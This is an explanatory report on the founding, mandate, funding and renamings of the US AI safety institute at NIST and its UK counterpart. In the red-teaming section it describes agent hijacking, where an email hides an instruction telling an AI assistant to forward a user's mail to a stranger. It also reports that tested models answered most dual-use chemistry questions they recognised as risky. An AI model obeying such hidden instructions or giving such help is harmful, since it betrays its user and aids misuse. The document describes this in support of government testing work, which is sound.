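# The US AI Safety Institute at NIST and the 2024 US–UK Agreement on Testing AI Models

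## NIST, the two institutes and the Bletchley summit

In November 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom each set up a government body to test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. The US AI Safety Institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes standards and measurement methods. The UK's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on testing models together. Both bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names, and the American one has changed its name twice, so this report calls them the US institute and the UK institute unless the name at the time matters.

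Neither of them regulates anybody. On the American side this follows from the choice of host.

### A measurement agency and its work on AI

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, to give American science and industry reliable weights and measures. It took its present name in 1988. NIST helps keep the official US time, sells reference samples that laboratories use to check their instruments, and publishes technical guides on subjects from building materials to encryption. Companies do not have to follow its guidelines unless a regulator, a legislature or a customer's contract requires it. For example, NIST wrote its 2014 Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance for companies, and in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to follow it. The order did not change NIST's own powers.

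NIST staff had tested AI systems long before anyone proposed an institute to do so. For decades they ran comparative trials of speech recognition, machine translation and face recognition software, and developers submitted their programs because a good result from a neutral examiner was valuable. In December 2019 they published a study of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. NIST published the error rates for each program but had no authority to take any of the programs off the market.

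NIST's main work on AI policy before the institute was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which Congress had asked for in a statute passed two years earlier. The framework is a guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible for the system and under what rules; "map" means identifying where the organisation will use it and whom it may affect; "measure" means testing it for those risks; and "manage" means deciding which risks to act on first, and how. A hospital that wanted software to rank emergency patients would name a responsible officer, ask which patients the software might rank wrongly, test it on past cases, and then fix, restrict or drop it. The framework sets no threshold above which a system is too dangerous to sell, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

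When it announced the institute's consortium of outside partners on 2 November 2023, NIST (2023) described the framework as a voluntary resource and gave the new institute the job of supporting its use. The institute's stated aim was to measurably improve organisations' ability to evaluate and validate AI systems. The framework called for companies to measure their systems, but in 2023 there was little agreement on how to measure a model that will attempt almost any task a user types in. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 had given NIST several jobs of this sort: a companion to the framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), guidance on watermarking AI-made content and authenticating human-made content, benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems.

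NIST was a plausible host because the work was measurement and because developers had reason to trust it. A developer who shows outsiders an unreleased model reveals trade secrets, and perhaps evidence of defects, and will do so more readily to an agency that cannot punish it. Jacob Taylor, then NIST's senior adviser for critical and emerging technologies, described the agency in the same notice as responsible for helping industry understand how to manage the risks of AI products, which is an advisory role. The Commerce Department could also place a new unit inside an existing agency at once, whereas a regulator with its own powers would have needed an act of Congress.

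The drawback is that companies willing to cooperate because they need not fear NIST may stop cooperating just as freely. NIST also usually works by open consultation and publication, which was a further difficulty because testing secret models for dangerous abilities calls for speed and discretion.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model when the two institutes opened but has long since ceased to be one. A chess program that beats every human player is not a frontier model, because it only plays chess. The frontier moves, so an institute that wants to keep up with it has to obtain access to each new generation of models.

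An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. One test, DualChem, measures both. Scale AI, which builds tests and data for AI developers, made it in partnership with the US institute and published it on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 chemistry questions, on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules, which experts chose and doctoral-level reviewers checked. The questions are "dual-use" because the same procedure might make a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about 67 per cent correctly.

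On safeguards, the researchers found that models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases, and their willingness to answer did not fall as the risk rose or the benefit shrank. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that had seen them in training would be recalling answers, and its score would mean little. The researchers were mainly interested in "uplift", the help that a novice gets from a model beyond what he or she already knows. Accuracy on expert questions is only indirect evidence of uplift, and measuring it directly would require comparing novices working with the model and without it.

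*Red-teaming* is evaluation in which the testers play the attacker. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruitment page for the US institute under its newest name, lists manual and automated red-teaming of AI agents among the work of one of the institute's teams. An agent is a model that can act for its user, for instance by reading mail or running code, and one of the risks the page lists for the team is agent hijacking. A tester might send an email to a mailbox managed by an AI assistant and hide in the text an instruction to forward all the other messages to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the team has found a weakness to report. A fixed set of questions gives scores that can be compared across models, while red-teamers try whatever might work. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the model is secure, since a more patient attacker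 might have got through.

*Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation of a model by outsiders before its public release. In May 2026 the US institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to do this. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Reducing safeguards helps testers find out what a model can do, because a model that refuses to explain how to break into a computer network may still know how. Testing before release also gives the developer time to change the model. It does not amount to approval, since the developer can release the model without a passing result.

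On 1 April 2024 the American and British governments signed a *memorandum of understanding*, a written record of what two parties intend to do together, which normally creates no legal obligation. With private partners, including Scale, NIST uses cooperative research and development agreements, contracts under US law that let a federal laboratory and an outside body share staff, equipment or data. No AI developer is a party to the 2024 memorandum, so each institute has to get access to a company's models from that company.

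### What a government AI safety institute can and cannot do

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded technical team that tests models, researches better ways to test them, and exchanges information with developers, other parts of government and its counterparts abroad. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute's task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its staff also write guidelines, assess foreign models for hidden backdoors, among other things, and work on evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The UK institute does much the same kind of testing and research for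 the British government.

Neither institute can license or ban a model, fine its maker, or order a company to hand a model over. If a test turns out badly, staff can inform officials, publish the results, and tell the developer, who may or may not fix the fault. Any further action is up to others, such as a minister, regulator or legislature. The US institute has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so testers need no agreement with the developer, but neither their findings nor a ban would recall the copies already in circulation.

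### The Bletchley summit

The American and British governments announced their institutes around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, its codebreaking centre during the Second World War. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had called the meeting to discuss the risks of frontier models, and about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil-society groups attended.

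The United States sent Vice-President Kamala Harris and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department includes NIST, to the summit. Ursula von der Leyen represented the European Commission and António Guterres the United Nations. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, attended, but most other heads of government, including President Biden, did not. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, whose invitation was the most disputed in Britain. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI also attended, as did academics including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

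On the first day, the British government published the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The signatories agreed to study the risks together but made no more specific commitments. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies, without China, agreed that governments should take part in testing models before and after release, especially for national security risks. This agreement was also voluntary, but it matters more for what followed because the companies publicly accepted the kind of testing that the institutes were about to attempt.

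The four announcements came within eight days. Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, Biden signed his order on 30 October, and the American institute was announced on 1 November, at the summit itself according to NIST's account the next day. The UK institute formally launched on 2 November. The dates alone don't show whether one government was following the other.

### Names and dates

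Before 2025, "AISI" may mean either institute, and the UK institute kept the abbreviation when it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change on 3 June. According to the Commerce Department, CAISI would continue to operate within NIST.

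The US institute's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows from Executive Order 14434, by which President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI on 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". The new name therefore doesn't set a capability threshold for the models the institute will test.

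The name changed on 29 or 30 September 2026. The order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 2 October, but NIST's careers page, last updated on 30 September, already uses CAISSI throughout. Press reports adopted the name within a fortnight; CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used it on 12 October. Older documents often keep the old name because the order does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents. For example, the GLM-5.2 assessment is still listed under "CAISI" on a page headed "CAISSI".

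| Body | Name | Abbreviation | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | US AI Safety Institute | US AISI | Announced 1 November 2023; until June 2025 |
| US institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAISI | 3 June 2025 to the end of September 2026 |
| US institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | CAISSI | Since 29 or 30 September 2026 |
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | UK AISI | Announced 26 October 2023, launched 2 November 2023; until February 2025 |
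| UK institute | AI Security Institute | UK AISI | Since February 2025 |

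## How the US institute was founded, April to November 2023

Four of the official acts that led to the two institutes took place in the eight days around the Bletchley summit. The earlier acts began in spring 2023, when the British government set up a team that at first had commercial aims as much as protective ones.

### The British taskforce, April to September

On 24 April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is an AI system trained on a very large amount of data to do many kinds of task; the language models behind ChatGPT are the best known. The government had first mentioned the taskforce in March, in an update of its foreign and security strategy. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had obtained Britain's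 Covid vaccines, and it would report directly to Sunak and Donelan.

Safety was one of several aims for the taskforce, which was to invest in infrastructure for foundation models and in AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities, so that Britain would not depend wholly on foreign suppliers, and expected large gains in productivity. They also wanted the models to be safe and reliable, and Britain to be a standard bearer for AI safety, but they did not propose that government staff should test companies' models before release.

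The taskforce's emphasis changed over the summer. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as chair, and in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* he linked the job to the coming global summit on AI safety. On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in a written statement to the UK Parliament. By 2 November the government was describing it as the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and said it had taken four months to build. That would mean the work on testing began around the start of July, more than two months after the funding.

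### What the American companies promised, July to September

The White House began with voluntary commitments on AI safety from seven companies, which it announced on 21 July 2023. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from ANSI, the body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.

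The AI companies' first pledge was to make sure their products were safe before releasing them to the public. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, lists security testing before deployment first, followed by sharing information about managing risks and investing in cybersecurity. Raimondo, who had helped to secure the pledges, later summarised them as promises to red-team models, reduce harmful capabilities and protect the models from unauthorised release.

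The leading developers had accepted testing before release in principle three months before either government announced an institute that might do some of it. But the White House set no common test and had no team of its own to repeat a company's experiments or check the results.

On 12 September, eight more companies signed, bringing the total to fifteen. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action and said that the administration was working on an executive order.

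### Sunak's speech, 26 October

Sunak announced the British institute at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, six days before the summit opened. His government had just published an analysis of AI risks, to which the intelligence agencies contributed. The risks included fraud, disinformation, cyber-attacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI, which Sunak called the most unlikely and extreme case.

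Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that the government had to test AI models itself because only their developers were then testing them for safety. He said the developers did not always understand what their models might become able to do and had reasons to hurry, and that only a government could properly assess risks to national security. He saw no sense in writing laws for something the government did not yet fully understand, so he proposed to build that understanding first. Britain would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute" to examine and test new types of AI for everything from bias and misinformation to extreme risks.

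Sunak based the plan on the taskforce, which had £100 million. He said this was more than any other country had spent on AI safety, and that AI companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models. For an institute that was going to test models, the access mattered more than the money, but he did not name the companies or the models, or describe the terms. He also did not give the institute an opening date or a budget of its own. He promised to make its work available to the rest of the world.

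On the same day, the White House announced that Vice President Harris would give a major speech on AI in London on 1 November and represent the United States at Bletchley Park on 2 November (Allen, 2023, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*).

### Executive Order 14110, 30 October

Biden signed his order four days after Sunak spoke. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it must be based on the Constitution or on laws passed by Congress. This one fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers immigration, jobs, civil rights, health care and much else. The parts relevant to the institute gave work to the commerce secretary and NIST.

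The most demanding of them concern the "dual-use foundation model". Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control by deception. A model with these abilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards against their use.

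Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely. Besides the companion to its risk framework, NIST had to extend its guide to secure software development to cover generative AI, and start work on benchmarks for harmful abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidance on red-teaming and work with the energy department and the National Science Foundation to help make test environments available.

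Biden asked NIST to write guidance on how developers should red-team, or attack, their own models, but not to test the models itself. The order gave the energy department, which runs the national laboratories and the work on nuclear weapons, the nearest thing to a government testing programme. The department had the same 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model could generate nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. Section 4.4 told the homeland security secretary to evaluate how far AI could help people make such weapons, and to consult private laboratories and outside evaluators.

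Section 4.2 is the part with legal force over companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets a president direct private industry for the sake of national defence, and told the commerce secretary to impose reporting duties within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. A company developing a dual-use foundation model, or intending to, would have to report:

- its training activities and plans, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
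- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters, which are in effect the model itself), and how it guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to improve the results.

NIST had three times as long to write that guidance as the secretary had to impose the reporting duty. So until the guidance was ready, Biden required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on a few named dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

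The order also gave Commerce a temporary rule, based on computing power, for deciding which models were covered. It applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines sat in one data centre, were linked by fast enough networks and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running continuously at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at that limit would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower, but officials would still know from the reports where someone could train a reportable model.

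Rappler, carrying a Reuters report, said that developers would have to share their test results before releasing a model to the public. Section 4.2 of the order requires reports "on an ongoing basis" and does not mention release. Raimondo told the summit that her department would "ask" developers for the information, but the verb in the order is "require". The section gave officials no power to hold back a model whose results alarmed them. It set no pass mark, so a company that truthfully reported bad results had complied.

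The secretary's other tasks were smaller and more scattered. The table lists the main ones alongside those already described, with dates calculated from the deadlines.

| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest clusters | Commerce secretary | 28 January 2024 |
| Propose rules making US cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models | Commerce secretary | 28 January 2024 |
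| Start work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | NIST | 27 April 2024 |
| Report on ways to label, trace and detect AI-made content | Commerce secretary | 26 June 2024 |
| Write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| Report to the president on powerful models whose weights anyone can obtain | Commerce secretary, through the assistant secretary for communications | 26 July 2024 |
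| Write guidelines for judging differential privacy | NIST | 29 October 2024 |

The DNA item concerns companies that make genetic material to order. NIST was to help work out how they should check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and who is asking for it. Differential privacy is a mathematical method for publishing facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn from them about a single member. Neither job has much to do with frontier models. Together, the assignments would have given NIST plenty to do for a year even without a new institute.

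### Where the institute's authority came from

Biden did not name or create an AI safety institute in the order. The closest wording is in section 2, a statement of general principles, where he wrote that safe AI requires "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" to test systems before people use them.

This can't have been because Biden was unwilling to create new bodies. He told the homeland security secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Despite its similar name to the institute's, the board was a committee of outside experts advising on critical infrastructure. Biden also ordered a task force on AI in health care and a council to coordinate the government's own use of AI, and he told the National Science Foundation to add at least four AI research institutes to the 25 it already funded. None of these had the job of testing frontier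 models.

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute two days after the order, in the press release *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The headline opens with the phrase "At the Direction of President Biden", and officials said in the release that the institute would support the responsibilities the order had assigned to the department. Raimondo told the summit that the institute would fulfil the order's priorities, and NIST described the institute and its consortium as part of its response to the order. All three gave the order as the reason for the institute, but none cited a section of it as the legal basis, and no section provided one.

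That leaves the ordinary power of a cabinet secretary to organise the work of an agency in her own department. Congress had already given NIST responsibility for work on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added section 278h-1 to the federal code, according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, CounselStack's online copy of part of the code. Under that section, NIST develops voluntary standards and guidelines for AI, including its risk framework. An office that researched measurement methods, wrote guidance and tested models with their developers' consent would be doing work that NIST could already do. Raimondo could give it a name, a head and a list of priorities on her own authority, but she could not give it any power that NIST lacked.

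The Commerce Department offered no legal explanation on 1 November, so this account is an inference from the order and the statute. It fits the department's later description of its own part. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) lists having "established, staffed and stood up" the institute among the things the department had done to carry out the president's policy. The account also explains why the institute could outlast the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

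The reporting duty in section 4.2 had a different legal basis, the Defense Production Act. It allowed the secretary to demand information about a model but gave NIST's staff no right to test one. From the start, then, the department could require companies to report what they had found, but it could test their models itself only if they agreed.

### The American announcement, 1 November

Two members of the administration announced the institute on the same day in different places, and the accounts have confused the two announcements. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* places Harris's announcement in a speech at Bletchley Park. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that she gave a policy speech in the UK and that the summit was in London.

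The White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), shows that Harris spoke at the US embassy in London from 1.43 to 1.59 in the afternoon. She said she would take part in Sunak's summit "tomorrow", which agrees with the plan her press secretary had published on 26 October. Raimondo spoke at Bletchley on 1 November. Harris talked to journalists there a day later (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*), which may have added to the confusion.

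Raimondo probably spoke before Harris. The Reuters report of Raimondo's speech, *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023), is stamped 7.20 a.m. with no time zone. If that is US Eastern time, the story was published at 11.20 a.m. in London, more than two hours before Harris spoke.

The administration's statements differed on whether the institute existed yet. Harris said that she and Biden "have established" it. *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the White House fact sheet for the trip, says the administration "is establishing" it. The Commerce Department and Raimondo used the future tense, which was more accurate because nobody that day named a director, a budget, a number of staff or an opening date.

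The fact sheet gave the fullest account of the institute's planned work. The institute would turn NIST's risk framework into practical guidelines, tools and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and would conduct evaluations itself, including red-teaming. It would also write technical guidance on subjects such as watermarks, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy for regulators considering new rules or enforcement. An agency with legal powers could adopt that guidance and make it binding.

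The department described the institute's role more cautiously. Its release gave the institute the lead in the government's work on AI safety, particularly in evaluating the most advanced models. But for specific tasks, officials promised to "facilitate" the development of standards and to provide testing environments for researchers. This was closer to NIST's usual role than the White House version, in which the institute's own staff would run the tests. None of the statements promised the institute access to models before they were released.

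Harris and Raimondo also described the problem differently. Harris wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her examples included AI-made biological weapons, an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a father who goes to prison because face recognition software is biased. Raimondo spoke about the danger that people would misuse the most advanced AI and the danger that it would not operate as its makers intended. NIST had experience with the kind of problem Harris described, particularly face recognition, but much less with the kind Raimondo described.

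Harris was more open than Raimondo about how little the voluntary approach guaranteed. She called the companies' commitments a minimum baseline because, she said, without regulation and strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and public safety. She asked Congress to legislate. Raimondo described the combination of voluntary measures and reporting requirements as an important step towards safe AI development.

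The American plans included cooperation with Britain from the first day. The White House fact sheet named "the UK's planned AI Safety Institute" as one of the foreign bodies the new institute would share information and research with, and the Commerce Department promised to work with the British institute to align the two institutes' activities. Raimondo (2023) made the firmest promise in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, where she welcomed the launch of the British institute, announced that the United States would create its own, and committed her government to "a formal partnership" between the two. The published text is the version prepared for delivery, but Sandle and Shepardson reported the same commitment from the speech itself. Raimondo gave no date and did not say what the partnership would involve.

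### The British launch, 2 November

Sunak launched the British institute on the second day of the summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the Frontier AI Taskforce became the institute, with Hogarth remaining as chair and the taskforce's advisory board continuing to advise. The government described this as putting the taskforce on a permanent footing, and Sunak committed to investing in the safe development of AI for the rest of the decade. Researchers were already at work, and they would have priority access to the government's new supercomputers, part of a £300 million programme.

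The institute's first job was to have testing processes in place before companies released the powerful models it expected in 2024, including open-source ones. It would test models before and after release. This plan was more definite than anything in the American statements of the day before, and it followed an agreement that afternoon between governments and companies on testing frontier models.

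Executives of all seven companies that had made the first commitments to the White House in July supplied statements welcoming the launch. Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely", while Nick Clegg of Meta spoke of helping to develop workable benchmarks. No executive committed in these statements to handing over a particular model by a particular date.

The British government also listed two partnerships as already agreed, one with Singapore and one with the US institute. Singapore's minister named an existing agency to do the work. The US institute was a day old, and NIST began inviting organisations to join its consortium that same day. In a statement for the British launch, Raimondo promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". Her earlier reference at the summit to establishing a partnership was more accurate, because the two governments did not sign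 their memorandum until 1 April 2024.

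## Mandate, staff, money and legal footing of the US institute

When Harris and Raimondo announced the US institute in November 2023, it had no director, staff or budget. The Commerce Department filled most of those gaps over the following year, and Biden added to the institute's duties. But almost everything it had came from decisions that a president or commerce secretary had made alone, and their successors could reverse those decisions in the same way.

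### The first leaders

Raimondo named two leaders on 7 February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, came from the White House, where she advised Biden on economic policy and had helped shape the domestic parts of his AI order. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had spent years at NIST and led its work on the AI Risk Management Framework. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly would manage the institute and coordinate with the rest of the government, while Tabassi would run its research, guidance and model evaluations.

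Kelly said at the time that her first priority was to carry out the tasks Biden had given NIST, and that she also hoped to make the institute a long-term asset for the country. The second aim was difficult because the tasks came from an executive order that the next president could cancel.

In April 2024 Raimondo added five more people. The best known was Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose staff tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. This gave him experience, rare in government, with the kind of test the institute was meant to run. VentureBeat had reported in March that some NIST staff objected to his expected appointment. They thought his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard an AI catastrophe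 as a leading danger, might compromise the agency's neutrality.

The other four were Adam Russell as chief vision officer, Mara Quintero Campbell as acting chief operating officer, Mark Latonero as head of international engagement, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, as senior adviser. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, but the staff who ran the tests have changed less than the leadership. Christiano stayed on, and *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, still lists him as head of AI safety. Transformer also describes the institute's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

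### The strategic vision and the guidance on misuse

Raimondo published the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, as governments met in Seoul for the successor to the Bletchley summit. It argued that people will benefit from AI only if it is safe, and that making it safe depends on a science that barely existed. The institute's three goals were to advance that science by testing advanced models and doing research, to turn the results into practices that developers could follow, and to help other organisations adopt them.

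The institute's mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Including individual rights kept Harris's broad idea of AI safety, at least on paper. It also meant that a small office had a remit ranging from faulty benefits software to biological weapons.

The institute's first large product was a draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which NIST numbered AI 800-1 and published on 26 July 2024, the deadline in Biden's order. The guide covers deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into computers. Its seven objectives follow the life of a model from planning to use.

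A developer planning a new model would first estimate what it might be able to do, perhaps from the performance of a smaller model, and identify who might abuse those abilities. It would then decide how much risk to accept, and protect the model's weights according to how much harm a thief could do with them. After training, the developer would measure the actual risk, including by red-teaming, and delay release until safeguards had reduced the risk to the level it had accepted. After release, it would watch for abuse and respond, and it would publish enough about these steps for outsiders to judge them.

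Like the older framework, AI 800-1 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. But it recommends setting that level in advance, which makes it harder for the company to decide after an alarming test that the result was acceptable.

NIST invited comments and published a second draft on 15 January 2025. The institute's staff added appendices on cyber-attacks and on chemical and biological misuse, and gave more attention to companies other than the original developer, such as those that host or adapt a model. They also stressed marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. That matters most for open-weight models, which their developers can't withdraw. Biden left office five days later, before NIST had issued a final version.

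Compliance with the guidance was voluntary, but the reporting duty in Biden's order would have given it some indirect force. A company that ignored the guidance could still have had to tell the Commerce Department how its model performed when tested by NIST's methods.

### The TRAINS taskforce

NIST's staff know a great deal about measurement but much less about building nuclear weapons, so in the autumn of 2024 the Biden administration tried to give them access to nuclear weapons experts.

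On 24 October Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the memorandum made the institute the centre of the whole government's approach to testing advanced models and authorised it to work with the intelligence agencies. On 20 November the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The first members came from the defence department, including the National Security Agency; the energy department and ten of its national laboratories; the homeland security department; and the National Institutes of Health.

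The members were to pool their experts and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint red-teaming and risk assessments in fields such as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. For example, the institute might know how to get reliable answers from a model and score thousands of them, while a weapons scientist at a national laboratory could judge whether an answer would help someone build a bomb. Some of the questions are secret, so a civilian office could not write such a test alone.

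The taskforce also gave the institute a unique role, since it was the only body in regular contact with both the AI companies and the security agencies. But this role, too, came from the president and the agencies that agreed to take part.

### Money

The first complaint about the institute's finances came in December 2023, when Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, wrote to the agency's director, Laurie Locascio. They understood that NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety through the institute, but they could find no public call for applications and no published criteria. Press reports had named the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, as a likely recipient.

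The committee's leaders also criticised AI safety research, saying that much of it cited work from within the same field and had not been properly reviewed by outside experts. They said NIST should hold it to the same standard as any other science. This was a serious objection to an institute whose purpose was measurement, and it came from members who broadly supported NIST. A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was still exploring a competitive process, had decided nothing, and would announce any opportunities publicly. The reply addressed the secrecy but not how NIST would judge quality in so young a field.

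The other complaint was that the institute had too little money. In March 2024 the *Washington Post* described leaks, mould and power failures in NIST's buildings, where staff were taking on the new work without a matching budget. That month Congress passed the institute's first appropriation, of up to $10 million, in a bill that cut NIST's total budget by about a tenth. Biden's budget proposal for 2025 included about $50 million for the institute and related work, but Congress funded that year largely by extending the previous year's spending.

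For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress again provided up to $10 million, the same as two years earlier, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer put the institute's total for the year at about $15 million. The rest came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help agencies replace old computer systems. Such a loan is a poor basis for a permanent staff because it runs out and the government normally expects an agency to repay at least part of it.

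News reports usually give $10 million a year, which is the appropriation alone. The $15 million figure also includes half of the loan.

### January 2025: the order goes

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

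The revocation did not close the institute, which could continue working under NIST's own statutory powers. The agreements that two AI companies signed with the institute in 2024 did not depend on the order either.

The institute lost the compulsory part of the scheme around it. Under Biden, companies had already begun sending the Commerce Department the reports the order required. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left. After January 2025 companies no longer had to report anything under the order, and there was no longer a presidential instruction to finish AI 800-1 or the rest of NIST's list.

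The institute also lost standing, though this is harder to measure. Reuters reported that the American delegation to the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, would not include anyone from the institute. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, which gave staff at an institute with "safety" in its title reason to be nervous.

### June 2025: a new name and a narrower mission

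In June 2025, Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name. He accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He could rename the institute without anyone's permission because Congress had never written the old name, or the institute itself, into law.

He changed the institute's mission as well as its name. The staff would still test models by agreement with their developers, but would concentrate on what he called demonstrable risks, meaning threats to national security, which remain the institute's focus. The new mission dropped individual rights and added assessing foreign AI systems and representing American interests against burdensome regulation abroad.

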